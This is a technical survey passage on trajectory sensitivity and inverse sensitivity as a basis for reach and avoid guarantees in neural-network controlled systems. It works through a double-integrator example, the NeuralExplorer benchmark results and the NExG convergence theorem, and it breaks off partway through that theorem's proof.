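# Trajectory sensitivity as a basis for guarantees in neural-network controlled systems

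## Trajectories, sensitivity and the claims they can support

In a neural-network controlled system, a trained neural network repeatedly computes the inputs to a physical process, such as a drone, a car or a legged robot, from the current state of that process. Control engineers call the process the plant and the network the controller. Each controller output changes the plant's state, which the controller then uses to compute its next output, so the two form a closed loop. A simulation covers only one starting state, but safety questions usually concern a whole region of them, such as whether a car that starts anywhere in its lane, at any of a range of speeds, can leave the road in the next ten seconds.

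Trajectory sensitivity is how much a trajectory changes when its starting state changes. Given one simulated trajectory and a limit on how far nearby trajectories can diverge from it, an engineer can draw conclusions about all of them. Donzé and Maler, in *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, applied this idea to oscillator circuits. Goyal and Duggirala (2020), in *NeuralExplorer*, later extended it to neural-network controllers by training a second network to predict the sensitivity. More direct methods, which push whole sets of states through the network and the plant, still require heavy computation. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, identify scalability as the central obstacle because the best solvers cannot yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomy applications.

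### The closed loop

The state $x$ of the plant is a list of $n$ numbers, for instance positions and velocities, and it changes according to a differential equation $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where $u$ is the input. A controller $g$ sets $u = g(x)$, and the closed loop becomes

$$\dot x = f(x, g(x)) = F(x).$$

The trajectory $\xi(x_0,t)$ is the state at time $t$ of the loop started at $x_0$. This notation is valid only if each start has exactly one trajectory, defined for all $t \ge 0$, which is not true of every differential equation. From $x=0$, the equation $\dot x = \sqrt{|x|}$ has one solution that stays at zero and others that leave it. From $x=1$, the solution of $\dot x = x^2$ tends to infinity as $t$ approaches 1. A Lipschitz condition rules out both problems by requiring a constant $L$ such that $\|F(x)-F(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|$ for every pair of states.

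Goyal and Duggirala point out that the controller only has to be Lipschitz for this, not differentiable. This matters because the most common unit in modern networks, the ReLU, computes $\max(0,z)$, which is not differentiable at zero. A ReLU network alternates affine maps with ReLUs. Each step increases distances by at most a fixed factor, so the product of these factors is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. If the plant is also Lipschitz in $x$ and $u$, each initial state has exactly one trajectory for all time. Exactly one trajectory also passes through each later state, so the closed loop can be run backwards. We write $\xi^{-1}(x,t)$ for the state from which the system reaches $x$ after time $t$.

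There is rarely a formula for $\xi$, so engineers use a simulator, a program that returns approximate states of a trajectory at sampled times. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) uses the output of a numerical solver at regular time steps, which is a list of states with no error bound. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (Fan and Mitra, 2015) requires a simulator that returns, for each sampled time, a small set guaranteed to contain the true state. Between two samples, the trajectory must stay inside the convex hull of the two neighbouring sets. Libraries such as CAPD and VNODE-LP compute simulations of this stricter kind for many nonlinear models.

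### A running example

A unit mass slides along a line without friction, and the controller pushes it with a force $u$. With $x_1$ for the position and $x_2$ for the velocity, the plant is the double integrator $\dot x_1 = x_2$, $\dot x_2 = u$. The controller is

$$u = -\mathrm{sat}(2x_1 + 3x_2),$$

where $\mathrm{sat}$ clips its argument to the interval from $-1$ to $1$. Two ReLU units suffice to build it, since $\mathrm{sat}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1) - 1$. The controller is therefore a real neural network, though one small enough to analyse by hand.

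While $2x_1+3x_2$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ the controller is unsaturated, and the loop is linear:

$$\dot x = Ax, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -2 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ are $-1$ and $-2$, so the mass settles at the origin without oscillating. Outside that band the force stays at $+1$ or $-1$ and no longer responds to the state.

### Sensitivity, forward and backward

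Goyal and colleagues define the sensitivity as the displacement at time $t$ that results from moving the initial state by a vector $v$:

$$\Phi(x_0,v,t) = \xi(x_0+v,t) - \xi(x_0,t).$$

Inverse sensitivity, a notion that Goyal and Duggirala introduced, runs the other way. It is the change of initial state that moves the state reached at time $t$ from $x$ to $x+v$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(x,v,t) = \xi^{-1}(x+v,t) - \xi^{-1}(x,t).$$

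Both definitions hold exactly for $v$ of any size. For small $v$, we can use a simpler object, the sensitivity matrix $S(x_0,t) = \partial \xi(x_0,t)/\partial x_0$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which component $i$ of the state at time $t$ changes with component $j$ of the initial state. To first order, $\Phi(x_0,v,t) \approx S(x_0,t)\,v$.

The matrix obeys a differential equation of its own, which one can derive in a few lines when $F$ is continuously differentiable. Every trajectory satisfies $\partial\xi/\partial t = F(\xi(x_0,t))$. Differentiate both sides with respect to $x_0$, exchange the order of the two derivatives on the left and apply the chain rule on the right:

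$$\dot S = J\,S, \qquad S(x_0,0) = I, \qquad J = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$, its matrix of partial derivatives, evaluated at the current point of the trajectory. The initial condition is the identity because shifting the start by $v$ shifts the state at time zero by $v$. Since the equation is linear in $S$, a numerical solver can integrate it alongside the trajectory. The network contributes the factor $\partial g/\partial x$, which does not exist at a ReLU's corner. Donzé and Maler give a formula for trajectories that cross a switching surface without grazing it, in which $S$ jumps in proportion to the difference between the two vector fields at the crossing. At a ReLU's corner this difference is zero, so $S$ does not jump.

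In the unsaturated part of the example $J$ is the constant matrix $A$, so the sensitivity matrix is the matrix exponential

$$S(t) = e^{At} = \begin{pmatrix} 2e^{-t}-e^{-2t} & e^{-t}-e^{-2t} \\ -2e^{-t}+2e^{-2t} & -e^{-t}+2e^{-2t}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S(1) \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.600 & 0.233 \\ -0.465 & -0.097 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It does not depend on the start, provided that the controller stays unsaturated.

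The trajectory starting at $(0.2, 0)$ reaches $(0.120, -0.093)$ at $t=1$. Moving the start to $(0.3, 0)$ gives $v = (0.1, 0)$, and multiplying $v$ by $S(1)$ gives a displacement of $(0.060, -0.047)$ at $t=1$. The new trajectory therefore ends at $(0.180, -0.140)$. This result is exact up to rounding and doesn't require a second simulation.

To go backward, suppose that the end state $(0.120, -0.093)$ should lie 0.01 further to the right, with its velocity unchanged. The inverse of $S(1)$ is

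$$e^{-A} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -1.952 & -4.671 \\ 9.342 & 12.060 \end{pmatrix},$$

and applying it to $(0.01, 0)$ gives a change of initial state of about $(-0.020, 0.093)$. The mass has to start at roughly $(0.180, 0.093)$, a little further left and with some velocity to the right. This shift is almost ten times as long as the one it produces. The loop contracts (the determinant of $S(1)$ is $e^{-3}$, so a patch of initial states shrinks to a twentieth of its area by $t=1$), and whatever the forward motion squeezes, the backward motion has to stretch. Strong contraction is usually welcome in a controller. It also means that hitting a chosen end state can take a large change of the start.

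### Why the matrix predicts only small displacements

A derivative describes a function near one point. Donzé and Maler put a size on what it leaves out. They define an expansion function, $E_{x_0,\varepsilon}(t)$, as the largest distance at time $t$ between the trajectory from $x_0$ and any trajectory that starts within $\varepsilon$ of it. If the right-hand side of the differential equation is twice continuously differentiable, there is a constant $M$ such that

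$$\bigl|\,E_{x_0,\varepsilon}(t) - \|S(x_0,t)\|\,\varepsilon\,\bigr| \le M\varepsilon^2 .$$

Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the predicted distance and cuts the bound on the error to a quarter. For affine dynamics the error is zero, so the matrix gives the expansion exactly.

The theorem proves that the constant $M$ exists but doesn't give its value. Donzé and Maler faced this problem when they tried to show that two oscillator circuits stay forever within a certain set of states. They sampled the initial set with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, judged $\varepsilon^2$ negligible compared with the sets they had computed, and concluded that the property holds. They conceded that without a bound on $M$ they had no formal proof.

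The missing term comes from the second derivative of the trajectory with respect to its initial state. *Interval Reachability Analysis using Second-Order Sensitivity* (2019) gives the equation for this derivative, which starts at zero and evolves under the same Jacobian $J$ as the sensitivity matrix $S$, with an added driving term that multiplies the second derivatives of the dynamics by two copies of $S$. The driving term is zero in a linear system, so the second derivative stays zero. In a nonlinear system, the second derivative builds up along the trajectory, and a displacement small enough for a good prediction at $t=1$ may be far too large at $t=10$.

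In the running example saturation spoils the prediction. Move the start from $(0.2,0)$ by $v=(1,0)$, to $(1.2, 0)$. The force now sticks at $-1$ until about $t = 0.41$, and the mass arrives at $(0.793, -0.576)$, where the matrix predicts $(0.721, -0.558)$. That is still tolerable. With $v = (3,0)$ the controller stays saturated throughout the first second. The true end state is $(2.7, -1)$ and the prediction is $(1.921, -1.488)$, wrong by 0.78 in position and 0.49 in velocity. Around this distant start the sensitivity matrix at $t=1$ is

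$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so two masses released side by side at rest do not approach each other at all. Derivatives taken along the trajectory from $(0.2,0)$, however accurate, hold no trace of this, because that trajectory never meets the saturated region.

### Reach claims and avoid claims

Let $\Theta$ be the initial set, the states from which the system may start, and let $T$ be a time limit. A reach claim holds if some allowed start leads to a target $G$:

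$$\exists x_0 \in \Theta \;\; \exists t \in [0,T]: \;\; \xi(x_0,t) \in G .$$

An avoid claim holds if no allowed start leads to the unsafe set $U$:

$$\forall x_0 \in \Theta \;\; \forall t \in [0,T]: \;\; \xi(x_0,t) \notin U .$$

Usage of the term "reach property" varies. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, reserve it for the stronger requirement that every initial state leads to the goal. Like an avoid claim, this requirement covers all trajectories, so one successful run does not prove it.

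One trajectory can prove a reach claim in the sense used here. In the example, let the initial set be the square of states with $x_1$ between 0.1 and 0.3 and $x_2$ between $-0.1$ and 0.1, and let the target be a disc of radius 0.01 around $(0.18, -0.14)$ at $t=1$. The start $(0.3, 0)$ is in the square and ends less than 0.001 from the centre of the disc, so its trajectory proves the claim, however the start was found. The proof requires that the simulator's error be smaller than the distance from the computed state to the edge of the target, and that the loop be free of disturbances. In the FABRIC model, a bounded perturbation acts at every step, so a state has many possible successors, and the states that may reach a set differ from those that must reach it. In the undisturbed loop $\dot x = F(x)$, they are the same states.

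When the target is the unsafe set, proving the reach claim disproves the avoid claim. Searching for a trajectory that violates the avoid claim is called falsification, and it is common in industry because it scales well. However, an unsuccessful search does not prove the avoid claim. Suppose that three simulations of the example start at $(0.1,0)$, $(0.2,0)$ and $(0.3,0)$, and that the unsafe set is a disc of radius 0.01 around $(0.150, -0.116)$ at $t=1$. All three miss the disc, but a trajectory from $(0.25,0)$, halfway between two of the starts, lands almost exactly at its centre. A grid ten times finer would find this disc but miss one a tenth as wide. The problem is worse if the loop is a black box, because no finite set of runs can rule out a narrow, unvisited region where the controller behaves quite differently.

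A bound on the distance between a simulated trajectory and its unsimulated neighbours closes the gaps. Fan and Mitra call such a bound a discrepancy function if it is proven and shrinks to zero as the two starting points approach each other. The crudest one needs only the Lipschitz constant $L$. Two trajectories that start a distance $d$ apart are at most $e^{Lt}d$ apart at time $t$. For the example, $L$ is about 3.70, so the bound allows distances to grow fortyfold in one second. Fan and Mitra object to this bound because it grows exponentially even for some systems whose trajectories converge, as the example's unsaturated trajectories do.

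The number of simulations a proof needs depends on how tight the sensitivity bound is. Suppose that every state with $x_1 \ge 0.25$ is unsafe at $t=1$ and that the square of initial states is unchanged. With the Lipschitz bound, a uniform grid needs about 15,000 simulations to cover the square with enough margin. With the exact sensitivity, one simulation is enough. The centre $(0.2, 0)$ arrives at $x_1 = 0.120$, and the first row of $S(1)$ adds at most $0.1 \times 0.600 + 0.1 \times 0.233 = 0.083$, so no trajectory from the square can pass 0.204. The argument is valid because $|2x_1+3x_2|$ never exceeds 0.9 on any of these trajectories before $t=1$, which keeps the loop in its linear region. The number of extra simulations that a poor bound requires rises steeply with dimension, and Goyal and Duggirala warn that even with the better bounds of existing tools, the number of trajectories might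 grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

The states within 0.083 of the centre's endpoint over-approximate the positions that the mass can have at $t=1$, meaning that they include every reachable state and possibly others. Most verification methods aim for such a set because the exact one is too hard to compute. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes computing it as intractable in general for nonlinear dynamics with neural controllers. If an over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, the avoid claim is proved. If the two overlap, the claim remains undecided, because the overlap may contain only states that no trajectory visits. Donzé and Maler's algorithm therefore returns "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". When the reachable set comes arbitrarily close to the unsafe set without entering it, no refinement changes "uncertain"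 to "safe".

### Deterministic, probabilistic and conditional guarantees

Proofs about closed loops differ in whether their conclusions hold with certainty or only with some probability, and in what they assume without checking. Fan and Mitra, for example, prove a deterministic soundness theorem for their verification algorithm. If the algorithm returns "SAFE", every trajectory from the initial set avoids the unsafe set up to the time limit, and if it returns "UNSAFE", at least one trajectory enters it. The theorem also guarantees that the algorithm will eventually return "SAFE" when some positive margin separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. The algorithm needs the equations of the system, a Lipschitz constant, the Jacobian and a simulator with proven error bounds, and the guarantee applies to the physical machine only as far as the equations describe it.

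A probabilistic guarantee holds with a stated confidence over random samples. The simplest form requires only a trusted simulator. For example, one can draw 459 initial states independently from a fixed distribution over the initial set and simulate each of them. If at least 1 per cent of the initial states, weighted by that distribution, led to the unsafe set, the chance that all 459 runs would be safe is at most $0.99^{459}$, which is just under 1 per cent. After 459 safe runs, one can therefore claim with 99 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the initial states, weighted the same way, are unsafe. This is weaker than an avoid claim because the sample may have been unrepresentative and because, even if it was not, a small set of initial states may still be unsafe. Stronger methods keep the confidence level but extend the claim to every initial state, for which they again need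 a bound between trajectories.

A conditional guarantee is a theorem with a premise that nobody has established for the system at hand. Goyal and colleagues prove that their search approaches its target if the distance between trajectories changes only by factors within known expansion bounds and if their trained network's errors stay below certain limits at every state. They acknowledge that the bounds may be hard to obtain in practice. A premise can also remain uncertain after an algorithm has tried to establish it. *Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity* (2018) estimates the range of the sensitivity matrix from a few sampled starting states, then widens it by searching for starting states whose sensitivity falls outside that range. The search can stop at a local optimum, so the paper describes the resulting range as probably accurate but not guaranteed.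 An over-approximation built on that range is certain to contain the reachable states only if the range is correct.

An unchecked premise matters more for an avoid claim than for a reach claim. If the premises of the NExG theorem fail, the search may move away from the target or stop making progress, but any trajectory that reaches the target still proves the reach claim, and a simulator with an error bound can confirm that it does. An avoid claim can't be checked this way, because the bound between trajectories is the only evidence about the initial states that nobody simulated. If the bound is wrong at even one of those states, the trajectory from that state may enter the unsafe set.

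## NeuralExplorer: learning inverse sensitivity from simulations

Steering a trajectory to a chosen state at a chosen time requires the inverse sensitivity. In the double-integrator example this was the inverse of a known matrix, but most closed loops have no such formula. Goyal and Duggirala note that if the loop is smooth, one can approximate the sensitivity by the first few terms of an infinite series in $t$. The series is hard to compute when the controller is not smooth or the system is hybrid, meaning it switches between differential equations. If the plant is a black box, there are no equations to expand. NeuralExplorer instead trains a neural network on ordinary forward simulations to approximate the inverse sensitivity, then uses the network to search for trajectories that reach a target.

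The idea grew out of a smaller experiment in 2019. In *Learning Robustness of Nonlinear Systems Using Neural Networks*, Goyal and Duggirala trained small networks to predict the forward sensitivity from 15 trajectories and tested them on five more. They hoped for relative errors below 10 per cent. The best network had an error of under 2 per cent on the Van der Pol oscillator, whose trajectories settle into a common cycle, but no network got below 90 per cent on the chaotic Lorenz system.

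### Training data from pairs of trajectories

Simulate the loop from two initial states, $x_0$ and $x_0'$, and let $x_t$ and $x_t'$ be the states reached at time $t$. The definitions of sensitivity and inverse sensitivity then give

$$\Phi(x_0,\; x_0'-x_0,\; t) = x_t' - x_t, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(x_t,\; x_t'-x_t,\; t) = x_0' - x_0 .$$

The second equation gives an exact value of the inverse sensitivity from two forward runs, up to the simulator's error. This avoids running the system backwards, which a black-box simulator may not allow and which would magnify numerical errors in a strongly contracting loop. In the running example, the runs from $(0.2, 0)$ and $(0.3, 0)$ yield one training example at $t=1$. Its input is the first run's end state $(0.120, -0.093)$, the displacement $(0.060, -0.047)$ and the time 1, and the correct output is $(0.1, 0)$. For a system with $n$ state variables, the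 network maps $2n+1$ numbers to $n$.

A few simulations produce many examples. Every prefix of a trajectory is a shorter trajectory, so each sampled time supplies a new value of $t$. Every suffix is also a trajectory, because the loop's future depends only on its current state. Goyal and colleagues report that NeuralExplorer pairs every trajectory with every other. Thirty trajectories form 435 pairs, and with 500 time steps each, prefixes alone give 217,500 examples.

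All of these examples still come from 30 runs, so they contain no information about regions that none of the runs entered. Goyal and Duggirala concede that they do not know how much data a given accuracy requires. They trained on 90 per cent of the data and tested on the rest, but they do not say whether they held back whole trajectories, as they had in 2019, or individual examples. If they held back individual examples, the test data came from the same runs as the training data, and the measured errors are probably too low.

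### The reachTarget search

The search algorithm, reachTarget, takes a target state $z$, a time $t$, an initial set $\Theta$, a tolerance $\delta$ and a limit on the number of iterations. It proceeds as follows.

1. Pick a random start $x$ in $\Theta$ and simulate from it up to time $t$.
2. Compute the miss, $w = z - \xi(x,t)$. Stop if its length is at most $\delta$ or if the iterations have run out.
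3. Feed the network the reached state $\xi(x,t)$, the miss $w$ and the time $t$. The output is an estimate of the change of initial state that would remove the miss.
4. Add this change to $x$, simulate from the new start and return to step 2.

The conference paper's prose gives the correct sign for the miss, but its pseudocode mistakenly computes it as $\xi(x,t) - z$. With an exact inverse sensitivity, this error would double the distance to the target at every step.

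In their conference talk, Goyal and Duggirala explained that a perfectly learned inverse sensitivity would reach the target in one step, and that NeuralExplorer iterates only because the network is approximate. In the running example, moving the end state 0.01 to the right required moving the initial state by 0.095. If the network's estimate of that change is off by a fifth of its length, the new initial state is off by 0.019. In the worst direction, the closed-loop system shrinks this error only to 0.015 by $t=1$, so the new trajectory can end further from the target than the old one.

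Every iteration ends with a real simulation, so a bad correction cannot be mistaken for one that reaches the target. Proving that the system can reach the target also requires checking that the successful trajectory starts in the initial set. The first trajectory does, but nothing in the pseudocode ensures that later ones do, so the search could end with a trajectory that reaches the target from a state outside the initial set.

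### Results on fourteen benchmarks

Goyal and Duggirala tested the method on 14 systems. Ten are continuous nonlinear systems, two of them chaotic (Rössler and Lorenz), and two are hybrid oscillators. Only two have neural-network controllers. One is Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb out, and the other is a quadrotor with six state variables. For each system they simulated a fixed number of trajectories, typically 30 or 50, and trained a network of eight layers with 512 neurons each, a design they chose by trial. All the networks used ReLU units except the one for Mountain Car, where sigmoid units (smooth S-shaped functions) did better. They attribute this to the sigmoids in the car's controller.

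The table gives the training time, the mean relative error of the learned inverse sensitivity, and the percentage of the initial distance to the target that remained after one and five iterations. The ranges cover ten targets per system, and each target's figure is an average over 500 repetitions.

| System | State variables | Training (minutes) | Error of inverse sensitivity | Distance left after 1 iteration | Distance left after 5 iterations |
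|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator | 2 | 67 | 29% | 23–74% | 1–12% |
| Buckling | 2 | 42 | 17% | 17–45% | 6–31% |
| Lotka | 2 | 40 | 13% | 21–45% | 9–22% |
| Jet engine | 2 | 34 | 26% | 19–28% | 0.6–14% |
| Van der Pol | 2 | 45.5 | 23% | 16–66% | 4–16% |
| Lac operon | 2 | 110 | 46% | 12–28% | 2–16% |
| Rössler | 3 | 115 | 7% | 20–34% | 6–14% |
| Lorenz | 3 | 67 | 8% | 29–58% | 5–17% |
| Steam | 3 | 58 | 5.7% | 31–67% | 8–30% |
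| Coupled Van der Pol | 4 | 75 | 16% | 34–60% | 7–18% |
| Hybrid oscillator | 2 | 77 | 7.7% | 13–29% | 1–10% |
| Smooth hybrid oscillator | 2 | 77.5 | 6.3% | 13–23% | 2–18% |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 10 | 70% | 8–22% | 3–12% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 25 | 16% | 10–67% | 2–13% |

The paper concludes that networks can learn sensitivity and inverse sensitivity on standard benchmarks with less than 20 per cent relative error. But the errors it reports for inverse sensitivity exceed 20 per cent on five of the 14 systems and average about 21 per cent over all 14. The largest, 70 per cent, is for one of the two systems with a neural-network controller.

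That figure is less serious than it looks, since relative error can be large simply because the true values are small. Mountain Car's mean squared error is the second lowest of the 14, and after five iterations the search had reduced the initial distance to every target by at least 88 per cent. The steam system's network had the lowest relative error, yet up to 30 per cent of the distance remained. Average error over test examples is evidently a poor guide to how well the search will do, because the search depends on the network's accuracy at the particular states and displacements it meets on the way to the target, and the average can be low even when errors there are large.

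The authors also claim a relative distance below 10 per cent "in almost all cases after 5 iterations". We can't check this from the ranges, which don't show how the ten targets are distributed between the two ends. Every system had at least one target below 10 per cent, and every system except the hybrid oscillator also had at least one above it. The authors set the tolerance at an absolute distance of 0.01 or 0.001, and after five iterations Mountain Car was the only system whose average distance was within 0.01 for all ten targets. They report that the search typically needs ten iterations to reach its target. Five iterations take between 31 and 669 milliseconds, so running more takes little time if they help.

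Goyal and Duggirala expect each new trajectory to make progress toward the target if the approximation is accurate enough, but they do not specify how accurate it must be, and they prove no convergence theorem. Goyal and colleagues later acknowledged this gap and suggested that the search stalls because part of the network's error remains even when the target is close.

### Predicting trajectories forward

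NeuralExplorer also trains a network $N_\Phi$ to approximate the forward sensitivity, which can take the place of most simulations. The designer picks many initial states but simulates from only a few of them. These simulated runs are called anchor trajectories. From an anchor that starts at $x_i$, the network predicts the trajectory from another start $x_j$:

$$\xi(x_j,t) \approx \xi(x_i,t) + N_\Phi(x_i,\; x_j-x_i,\; t).$$

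A numerical solver has to compute each state from the one before it, whereas the network can go directly to the time of interest and evaluate all the initial states in parallel. Goyal and Duggirala demonstrated this on the Van der Pol oscillator by sampling a cluster of initial states around a reference state and plotting the predicted trajectories alongside simulated ones. They also used the network in a search that predicts trajectories from a cloud of initial states, picks the initial state whose predicted trajectory comes closest to the unsafe set, simulates from there to obtain a new anchor, and repeats.

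Thousands of predicted trajectories plotted together resemble the reachable set, and the paper describes them as a way to estimate it. They are not an over-approximation, because each predicted state may be wrong by an unknown amount and the average error on test data does not bound the worst-case error. Even perfect predictions would cover only the sampled initial states and leave gaps between them, as simulations do.

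Such a picture can also be wrong about whole regions. A network trained only on unsaturated runs of the running example could apply the sensitivity matrix from those runs everywhere. For the start at $(3.2, 0)$, it would then place the mass well short of its true position. If positions above 2.5 are unsafe, the picture would show the mass as safe when it is actually in the unsafe set.

A related method, *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), runs into the same difficulty. It trains a network to approximate the system's differential equation and then searches the learned model for violations. Where training trajectories are missing, the model may be inaccurate, and the search can return a violation that the real system does not have. The method adds these false alarms to its training data, which improves the model in the regions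 where it was wrong. It is harder to repair the opposite error, where the model predicts a safe trajectory but the real one is unsafe, because no alarm is raised and nobody has a reason to simulate that initial state.

### Why designers might want it

Goyal and Duggirala have in mind a designer whose controller has passed a handful of tests, for example that the output settles within $\delta$ of a set point. The designer would now like a test that comes closer to failing, but has no systematic way to construct one. Falsification tools do not quite meet this need, because they look for a single violation and require the specification as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. With reachTarget, the designer only has to name a state and a time.

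NeuralExplorer demonstrates this kind of exploration on Mountain Car by searching for how far up the left hill the car can go and still reach the top of the right one. The search uses an ordered list of targets over an interval of times. It found about 1.17 for starting positions between $-0.55$ and $-0.45$, and 1.30 when the range was widened to between $-0.60$ and $-0.40$. The paper takes the second result as evidence that the network generalises beyond its training runs. Both numbers are only lower bounds on the true maximum.

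A trained network also remains useful when the specification changes, because sensitivity depends on the closed loop and not on the unsafe set. S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool, scores each trajectory by its distance from violating the specification and uses random optimisation to lower the score, so it has to recompute the scores if the specification changes. On one benchmark, S-TaLiRo took 121 seconds to find a violation with one way of computing distances and 11 seconds with another, while NeuralExplorer took 2.5 seconds. S-TaLiRo was faster in some other examples, and the authors left the reasons to future work. They also acknowledge that NeuralExplorer's speed depends on first training the network, which took between 10 and 115 minutes on the 14 systems in the table. The training time is worthwhile over many searches on the same loop, but the network has to be trained again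 whenever the designer retrains the controller, because a new controller makes a new closed loop with a different sensitivity.

Goyal and Duggirala call it a crucial advantage that inverse sensitivity helps the designer even when the search finds no unsafe trajectory. An ordinary falsification tool then leaves the designer with a set of safe runs and no explanation. With the inverse sensitivity, the designer can see in which direction, and how far, the initial state would have to move for the trajectory to enter the unsafe set. One variant of the method samples states around the unsafe set, runs reachTarget on each and colours the initial states it visits by how close their trajectories come to the unsafe set. On the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, the resulting map showed that trajectories from one corner of the initial set entered the unsafe set or came much closer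 to it than those from the opposite corner. The designer can use such a map to decide where to test next, but it leaves blank the initial states that the search never visited.

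## NExG: the theorem that the search reaches its target

NeuralExplorer uses its network to estimate the change in initial state that would close the whole gap to the target in one step, but nothing guarantees that the next trajectory ends closer to the target. Its successor, NExG, closes the gap in smaller steps, so its network only has to be accurate for small displacements. Goyal and colleagues prove that this search, ReachDestination, gets within a computable distance of any target if the system and the network meet certain conditions.

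### The ReachDestination algorithm

The algorithm has two new settings. The scaling factor $s$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the miss that each step is meant to remove. The correction period $p$ is the number of steps between simulations. The search takes a target $z$, a time $t$, a tolerance $\delta$ and an initial set $\Theta$, and runs as follows.

1. Simulate from a start $x_0$ in $\Theta$ and compute the miss $w = z - \xi(x_0,t)$. Stop if its length is at most $\delta$ or if the simulations have run out.
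2. Use the network to estimate the change of start that would move the end state by $sw$, and add this change to the start. If the new start lies outside $\Theta$, replace it with the nearest point of $\Theta$.
3. Add $sw$ to the end state without simulating, as if the change had worked perfectly. Do steps 2 and 3 a total of $p$ times with the same $w$.
4. Simulate from the resulting start and return to step 1.

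Replacing a start outside the initial set $\Theta$ with the nearest point of $\Theta$ fixes a flaw in reachTarget, which could find a trajectory that began outside the set. Each new simulation corrects the search by replacing the predicted end state with the true one. Simulations can take a lot of computation, so Goyal and colleagues measure the efficiency of a search by how many it needs. In one of their illustrations, simulating after every fourth step instead of every step cut the number of simulations from 23 to 7.

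With an exact inverse sensitivity, $p$ steps would move the end state by $spw$, leaving a gap of $(1-sp)w$ to the target. For $s = 0.25$ and $p = 2$, each correction would halve the distance, so a search that began 0.2 from its target would come within 0.004 after six corrections.

### The conditions of the theorem

The first condition concerns the closed loop. There must be expansion bounds that limit the factor by which the distance between two trajectories changes:

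$$\eta_1(t) \;\le\; \frac{\|\xi(y,t)-\xi(x,t)\|}{\|y-x\|} \;\le\; \eta_2(t).$$

These bounds must hold for any two different starts $x$ and $y$ and all times $t$ up to $T$. The upper bound $\eta_2$ limits how far an error in the start can displace the end state. The lower bound $\eta_1$ limits how far the search may need to move the start, because moving the end state by $v$ requires a change of at most $\|v\|/\eta_1(t)$. The theorem divides by $\eta_1$, so $\eta_1$ must be positive.

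The network $N$ that approximates the inverse sensitivity must also satisfy an error limit with a relative and an absolute part:

$$\|N(x,v,t) - \Phi^{-1}(x,v,t)\| \;\le\; \varepsilon_{rel}\,\|\Phi^{-1}(x,v,t)\| + \varepsilon_{abs}.$$

The limit must hold at every state $x$, for every time up to $T$, and for every displacement $v$ no longer than a radius $r$. Its relative part shrinks with the change the network has to predict, while its absolute part stays fixed.

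From these quantities Goyal and colleagues define

$$\gamma(t) = 1 - \varepsilon_{rel}\,\frac{\eta_2(t)}{\eta_1(t)}, \qquad r_\varepsilon(t) = \frac{\varepsilon_{abs}\,\eta_2(t)}{\gamma(t)},$$

and require that $\gamma(t) > 0$ and $r_\varepsilon(t) \le r$ for every $t$ up to $T$. The state space must be the whole of $\mathbb{R}^n$, and so must the initial set, so that the search may start anywhere. Finally, if $d_0$ is the distance between the first trajectory's end state and the target, the scaling factor must satisfy

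$$\frac{r_\varepsilon(t)}{d_0} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min\!\left(\frac{r}{d_0}, \frac{1}{p}\right).$$

Under all these conditions, the distance $d_k$ after $k$ corrections obeys

$$d_k \;\le\; \bigl(1 - sp\,\gamma(t)\bigr)^k d_0 + \frac{r_\varepsilon(t)}{s}.$$

The first term shrinks by a constant factor with each correction. The second is an error floor, and the theorem does not guarantee that the search gets any closer to the target than that. Goyal's (2022) dissertation, *Behavioral Validation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, states the same theorem for "sufficiently small" $s$, which omits the lower limit on $s$ that the proof needs.

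### The proof

Let $x_0$ be the current start, $x_t$ its end state and $w = z - x_t$ the miss, with length $d_k$. The ideal change of start for this round is $\Phi^{-1}(x_t, spw, t)$, which would move the end state by exactly $spw$. The network does not estimate this change in one piece. But the ideal change is a telescoping sum:

$$\Phi^{-1}(x_t,\, spw,\, t) = \sum_{l=1}^{p} \Phi^{-1}\bigl(x_t + (l-1)sw,\; sw,\; t\bigr).$$

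Each term is the difference between the starts that lead to two neighbouring points on the line from $x_t$ towards $z$. Adding the terms cancels the intermediate starts. The network estimates these terms in its $p$ calls, because step 3 moves the end state along the same line. The total error in the start is therefore at most the sum of the $p$ network errors.

Each call involves a displacement of length $s d_k$, so the exact answer is no longer than $s d_k/\eta_1$, and the network's error is at most $\varepsilon_{rel}\, s d_k/\eta_1 + \varepsilon_{abs}$. The simulation then carries the accumulated error forward to time $t$, which multiplies it by at most $\eta_2$. The new end state lies within

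$$p\,\eta_2\left(\varepsilon_{rel}\,\frac{s\,d_k}{\eta_1} + \varepsilon_{abs}\right)$$

of the point it was meant to reach. That point is $(1-sp)d_k$ from the target. Adding the two distances gives

$$d_{k+1} \;\le\; (1-sp)\,d_k + sp\,\varepsilon_{rel}\frac{\eta_2}{\eta_1}\,d_k + p\,\eta_2\,\varepsilon_{abs} \;=\; (1-sp\gamma)\,d_k + p\,\eta_2\,\varepsilon_{abs}.$$

This step relies on the network's error limit, which covers only displacements up to $r$. The upper limit on $s$ ensures that $s d_0 \le r$, so the first round is covered. Later rounds are also covered if the distance never exceeds $d_0$. If $d_k \le d_0$, the inequality gives $d_{k+1} \le d_0$ as long as $p\eta_2\varepsilon_{abs} \le sp\gamma d_0$. Dividing this condition by $p\gamma d_0$ gives the lower limit on $s$.

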